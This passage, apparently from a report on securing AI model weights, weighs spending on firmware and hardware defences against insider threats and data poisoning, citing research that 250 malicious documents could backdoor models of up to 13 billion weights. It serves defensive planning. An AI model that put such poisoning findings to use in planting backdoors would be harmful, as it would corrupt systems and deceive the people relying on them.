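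### What to pay for first

Most of this money would arguably do more good elsewhere, because an attacker who can bribe an employee, steal a password or poison training data has little need for a firmware implant. Banerjee and Aarne, who worry most about poisoned data, cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, and RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before paying for the next.

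The objection is strong against the most expensive measures. A company that doesn't yet control who can copy or edit its weights gains little from imaging chips or designing its own. Isolation also reduces productivity, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow researchers down. Companies that adopt a cheaper substitute and treat it as equivalent may get little of the protection while still bearing much of the burden.

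Defences against firmware and hardware compromise are easier to justify when they also stop ordinary attacks. An isolated management network blocks criminals as well as spies. Re-execution can expose a change to the weights in memory whether it came from a DPU, a malicious Python module or an employee, and it can also find unintentional errors. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes made its models put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. A company could justify checking 1% of its models' answers for quality control alone.

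Timing also complicates the advice to finish the lower levels first. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so a buyer who waits for evidence of an attack will then wait years for the hardware. RAND makes a similar exception for measures with long lead times. Asking for these features now costs a large buyer relatively little, whereas replacing a cluster of accelerators that lack them could cost billions of dollars.
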